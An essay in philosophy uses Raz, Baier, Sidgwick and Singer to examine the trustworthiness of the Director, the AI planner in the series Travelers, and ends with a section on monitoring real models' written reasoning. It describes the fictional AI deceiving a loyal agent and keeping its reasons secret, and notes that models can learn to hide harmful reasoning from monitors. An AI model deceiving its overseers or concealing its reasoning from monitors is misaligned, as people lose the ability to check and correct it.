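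Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's two main conditions for legitimate authority. The normal justification thesis requires that a person be likely to act better on reasons she already has by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons be more important than deciding for herself. Raz also expects an authority to base its orders mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them.

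Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well has reason to obey, even if she has no interest in inflatable toys, because the board is better placed to manage the marina. She should let the rule replace the reasons the board was supposed to weigh, rather than add it to them. Raz calls this pre-emption.

The agents' argument is close to the normal justification thesis. Travelers volunteered to save humanity, so they already have a reason to do it, and they expect to do it better by following the Director's orders. Pre-emption also explains why they don't reconsider each order. If the Director has already compared thousands of possible futures, an agent who repeats the comparison with less information will probably reach a worse decision.

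But Raz's account gives an agent more room to question orders than the travelers usually take. An order replaces only the reasons that the authority was meant to consider. Arguably, an agent may still act on a fact that the Director could not have known, such as the unfinished cure that existed only in Trevor's memory. She may also check that the order is genuine, just as a yacht club member can check that the notice on the gate came from the board without reopening the debate about water toys.

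The independence condition also protects some personal decisions. Whether to have a child is an obvious candidate, although Protocol 4 forbids travelers from having children. Placani points out that people may have no way to compare the value of a better result with the value of deciding for themselves. MacLaren faces something like this on the plane in "Bishop". He can understand why he must survive for the mission, but he has no obvious way to weigh that against his choice to save Kat.

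Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority satisfies the conditions, because otherwise their obedience is "haphazard". This requirement is especially hard for the Director to meet. Placani doubts that the normal justification thesis can give people this knowledge. She argues that it may give them reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without giving them reason to believe that it is. Rick Hall, for example, accepts the Director's orders long after he has stopped believing in its program.

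One could reply that an agent in the middle of a mission needs only a good working assumption. This is fairly convincing for the travelers, who often have to act before they can be certain of anything. Placani considers the objection that asking for more than acceptance may be asking too much, but answers that this doesn't close the gap between acceptance and belief. Even a working assumption needs some evidence, and it should change when the evidence does.

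Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's test, the normal justification thesis, is an inadequate test of legitimacy for political authorities. His objection applies to the Director because it rules the people the travelers left behind as well as commanding the travelers. Even if every traveler did better by obeying it, the survivors of Shelter 41 could reasonably ask who gave it the right to govern them.

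### What the Director's record proves

Travelers have plenty of evidence that the Director has accurate records. It sends them to the right place at the right second, and the historians' update contains winning lottery numbers. But a planner also has to work out what will happen once an intervention has made those records obsolete, and having accurate records doesn't show that the Director can do this.

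In "17 Minutes", the Director makes nine attempts and learns from each failure. That counts in its favour, but an agent who gets one of the early orders would be wrong to assume that the Director has already found a plan that works.

Missions that succeed are better evidence of planning, but the travelers see mainly the immediate result. They know that the asteroid missed, but can't easily find out whether the future improved. Placani describes a related problem for Raz. If it is unclear what the right reasons require, people may be unable to tell whether an authority has helped them act on those reasons. "Save humanity" is unclear in this way. Deflecting the asteroid may have saved many lives in the present without doing much for the future, and the travelers have no agreed way to weigh present benefits against future ones.

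The Director's competence also varies with the subject. An agent should defer to it about the path of a meteorite or the time of a recorded plane crash, since her own guess would be worthless. She has less reason to defer about how a neglected boy will respond to the first adult who stands up for him. The order to kill Aleksander, which the Director later cancelled, apparently didn't allow for the effect of the boy's day with MacLaren. But the agents had lost touch with him after the rescue, so they weren't good judges either.

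Ordinary travelers had limited reason to rely on the programmers' word about the Director, even though the programmers knew how it worked. Even Grace was sometimes wrong about what it would do, and an ordinary traveler had no way to tell her from a traitor such as 0029.

An agent can also look at whether the Director changes its orders. A planner that never changed its orders would be ignoring new information, so the cancelled execution is some evidence of competence. It also shows that an order to kill can be wrong until the last few seconds, which gives an agent good reason to wait as long as possible before carrying one out, even if she trusts the Director completely.

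### Whether it wants what its agents want

A very competent planner with the wrong aims would be more dangerous than a clumsy one. Baier's work is more useful here than Raz's because she was interested in how people come to depend on each other's good will. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she initially defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will. A person who trusts someone gives them the chance to harm her and is confident that they won't.

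The acceptance doesn't have to be a decision. Baier (1997) explains in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* that by acceptance she didn't mean anything like accepting an offer of marriage, and that a person can trust without having imagined being betrayed. Her earlier paper discusses the trust of small children, who depend on their parents before they can judge them. MacLaren's generation is in a similar position, because the Director was running their world before they were born. By the time they volunteered, many of them had probably trusted it for as long as they could remember.

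Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his habits, and if he had slept late one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. An agent could rely on the Director in the same way, as an accurate instrument. To trust it in Baier's sense, she has to think it can have good will towards her. The series gives her some grounds for this, since the Director apologises to Trevor for his illness and sends Grace a hug.

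Baier then asks what a person trusts somebody with. A parent who trusts a babysitter with a child doesn't also trust him to repaint the nursery purple, however kind his intentions. The travelers have trusted the Director with the future of humanity and with their own lives, but it is much less clear that they have trusted it with the people they love. MacLaren knew the dangers of his mission when he volunteered, but he hadn't yet met Kat, whom he later came to love.

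Anyone who looks after something valuable needs discretion, the freedom to decide what to do as circumstances change. Baier warns that this discretion leaves the person who trusts vulnerable to "not yet noticed harm, or to disguised ill will". A surgeon who harms a patient on purpose can pass it off as an honest mistake. The Director has far more discretion than a surgeon. It could describe almost any death as necessary for the plan, and the agents couldn't prove otherwise. They sometimes make this excuse for it, as Trevor does after the order to kill Aleksander.

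Baier thinks the best reason to trust someone with a thing is that they care about it too, so harming it would also harm them. The Director passes this test quite well when it comes to humanity's survival. It ordered the asteroid mission even though a different future might never have built the Director. It also went to great lengths to secure the meteorite its existence depends on, but that could serve either humanity or itself.

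People who care about the same thing can still disagree about how to look after it. Baier's example is a traditional father who leaves the children to their mother. He can sensibly trust her even when he doesn't understand her decisions, as long as they disagree only about minor things or she knows better. He would be foolish to trust her if he learned that she was raising the children to overthrow him. The Director and its agents fall between these cases. They agree about saving humanity, but the Director will sacrifice people whom an agent would spare.

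This disagreement is likely to grow the longer an agent stays in the past. When the travelers arrive, the mission is almost all they have. Later they still want to save humanity, but Carly is also fighting for custody of a baby, Marcy loves David and MacLaren wants to stay married. Even if the Director's aims never change, it becomes less true that it wants what its agents want.

The Director's own assurances can't show that it is trustworthy, because a Director with worse aims could give the same ones. Grace's trial also showed that the Director will deceive a loyal agent if the mission requires it.

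Baier also offers a moral test of trust, which is whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. Love, concern for a shared good and professional pride usually survive this knowledge and may even grow stronger, while fear and gullibility usually don't. If a wife realises that her husband relies on her fear of his revenge, she has reason to look for ways to escape it.

The Director relies on the travelers' commitment to the mission, their ignorance, and the threat of overwriting. The travelers can know that it relies on their commitment without resenting it. Its reliance on their ignorance fits an exception that Baier makes for national security officers, whom people can trust while knowing that the officers keep secrets from them. Under Protocol 2, the travelers likewise know that they aren't supposed to know everything. The threat of overwriting is harder to defend.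 Baier accepts that some fear has a place in policing, but she says there is something "morally rotten" in trust that depends on threats.

Kat's trust in MacLaren fails the test much more clearly, because it depends on her not knowing that her husband is dead.

Baier didn't want people to apply her test all the time. "Trust is a fragile plant", she writes, and examining its roots may kill it even if they are healthy. She suggests saving the test for cases where some distrust already exists. This partly supports Grace's fear that too much bad news would paralyse the travelers. But once the Faction began to forge orders, the travelers had grounds for distrust, and leaving their trust unexamined became riskier than examining it.

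### Who sent the order

An agent who doubts that an order really came from the Director may do better to follow her own judgement, even if the Director's is more reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that her judgement is right 60% of the time, genuine orders 90% of the time and forged orders 10% of the time. If *p* is the probability that an order is genuine, the probability that obeying it is right is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. This is greater than 0.6 only when *p* is greater than 0.625, so she should obey only if she is more than 62.5% sure that the order is genuine.

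Improving the Director would hardly lower this threshold. Even if its genuine orders were always right, the agent would still need to be about 56% sure that it had sent them. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an agent who wrongly delays a killing can often carry it out later, and she can't undo a wrongful one. She should therefore be well over 62.5% sure that an order is genuine before she shoots a friend.

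While the Director was offline, the team's orders were almost certainly fake, but the agents acted as if they were almost certainly genuine. The Director's good record couldn't have protected them and may have made things worse, because people who have obeyed a long series of successful orders are easier to fool with a false one.

The Director's willingness to change its orders has a similar drawback. Travelers are used to children suddenly telling them to abort, so an enemy can stop a mission by sending the same message. Even a truthful programmer can help only if she can check where a message came from, and none of the people arguing in the barn in "Grace" can do that.

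Placani mentions an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman that fits the orders to kill MacLaren. Someone may believe that a very tall ladder is stable and still refuse to rely on it until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Boyd does something similar when she listens to MacLaren in the parking garage. She can do this without concluding that her order is false, as long as she sees that she should check before shooting him.

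Agents who obey a forged order in good faith aren't necessarily to blame for it. Placani also discusses Ulrike Heuer's argument that a false belief can explain an action, and may excuse it, but generally can't justify it. Derek, the doctor whom the Faction tricked into making the drug that spread the plague, has a good excuse because he had little reason to suspect anything. MacLaren's team has a weaker excuse for killing Congressman Bishop, because its members already knew that Grace had reset the Director and that the Faction might be sending people to the past.

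### May a planner keep its morality secret?

So far, the secrecy has been a problem for the agents, but some philosophers have argued that the person who keeps a secret can be right to do so. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, was a utilitarian, which means he thought the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he asked whether utilitarians may make exceptions to ordinary moral rules.

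*Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the Polish version of a paper by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defending Sidgwick, recounts how he divided society into enlightened utilitarians, who could live by refined and complicated rules that allowed exceptions, and everyone else, who could not. He thought that ordinary people might do harm if they tried to make such uncertain calculations. He concluded that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

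The Director's relationship with its agents looks much like this. Protocol 3 forbids travelers to kill or save anyone, but the Director can make exceptions based on calculations that no traveler could follow. Protocol 2H even includes Sidgwick's last step, which is to keep the secrecy itself secret. Under Protocol 2, travelers know that there are things they mustn't know, but Philip's team doesn't know about the historians' updates until he breaks the rule and tells them.

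Sidgwick recognised that this can do harm, because concealment usually damages a person's habit of telling the truth. Philip invents a messenger to explain his lottery numbers, and MacLaren gives Kat one false story after another. Both began lying to protect a mission, but MacLaren ends up lying to save his marriage.

Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence. The phrase suggests a small elite that governs people by principles it would never explain to them. It fits the travelers uncomfortably well, because they arrive from elsewhere, live among people whose customs they have studied, and take over the bodies of some of them for a purpose the locals had no part in choosing.

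De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer such critics in the original English paper, *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), which they later developed into a chapter of their book *The Point of View of the Universe*. They defend consequentialism, the broader view that whether an action is right depends on its results. They argue that if results are what count, it can sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public, because publicity has results of its own. For instance, the Director might do some good by secretly curing one child, but cause chaos if every parent in the world learned that it could.

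Brad Hooker, one of the philosophers they criticise, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He had accepted that moral rules must be suitable for people to know, teach and use to justify their behaviour to others. He associates this requirement mainly with John Rawls, who traced it to Kant.

Hooker's requirement helps separate secret facts from secret rules. A hospital keeps its patients' records private, but anyone can know and defend its rule of doing so. The Director could defend some of its secrecy in the same way. "We don't tell agents what an enemy could force out of them" is a rule that agents can accept in advance. The Director would have much more trouble announcing that it takes only the bodies of people who are about to die, except when a mission needs somebody else, because the people who might become exceptions would be unlikely to agree.

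Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer's defence of secrecy is correct, it doesn't help an agent much. It shows that a planner could be right to hide its reasons. But to know whether the Director is right to do so, the agent would have to know the consequences, which the Director is hiding. The defence doesn't help her tell a good planner from a bad one, since either could offer it.

The economist Bryan Caplan accused Singer of telling a "noble lie" by publicly asking people to give less to charity than his principles demand, so as not to put them off. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Caplan claims that a later interview with Singer confirmed this. Whether or not Caplan is right, someone who openly defends secret morality gives his listeners a reason to wonder which of his public statements he means. Singer at least made his case in print, where Caplan and others could challenge it, while few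 travelers ever get to argue with the Director.

### Reading the reasoning of real AI systems

Developers of real AI systems also want to know why a system does what it does. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. Developers can read this text, or have another AI model read it, and look for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm.

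In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning offers a useful but fragile way to monitor it. Models often have to write down steps to solve a hard problem, so a reader may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. But the written reasoning can be incomplete, and some bad behaviour will escape notice. Changes in how developers train or design models could also make the reasoning less informative. For example, if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to leave the harmful parts out.

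Most travelers usually see only an order, so even imperfect access of this kind would give them more than they have. They would still have to ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones, as Simon should have done when 001 gave him a reason to build the transfer machine.

The comparison can't go much further, because the Director is fictional. Wright and the other writers chose how benevolent to make it and when the travelers' trust in it would prove justified. Developers have no assurance that a real system is benevolent, and a good outcome in the series is not evidence that trusting one would turn out well.
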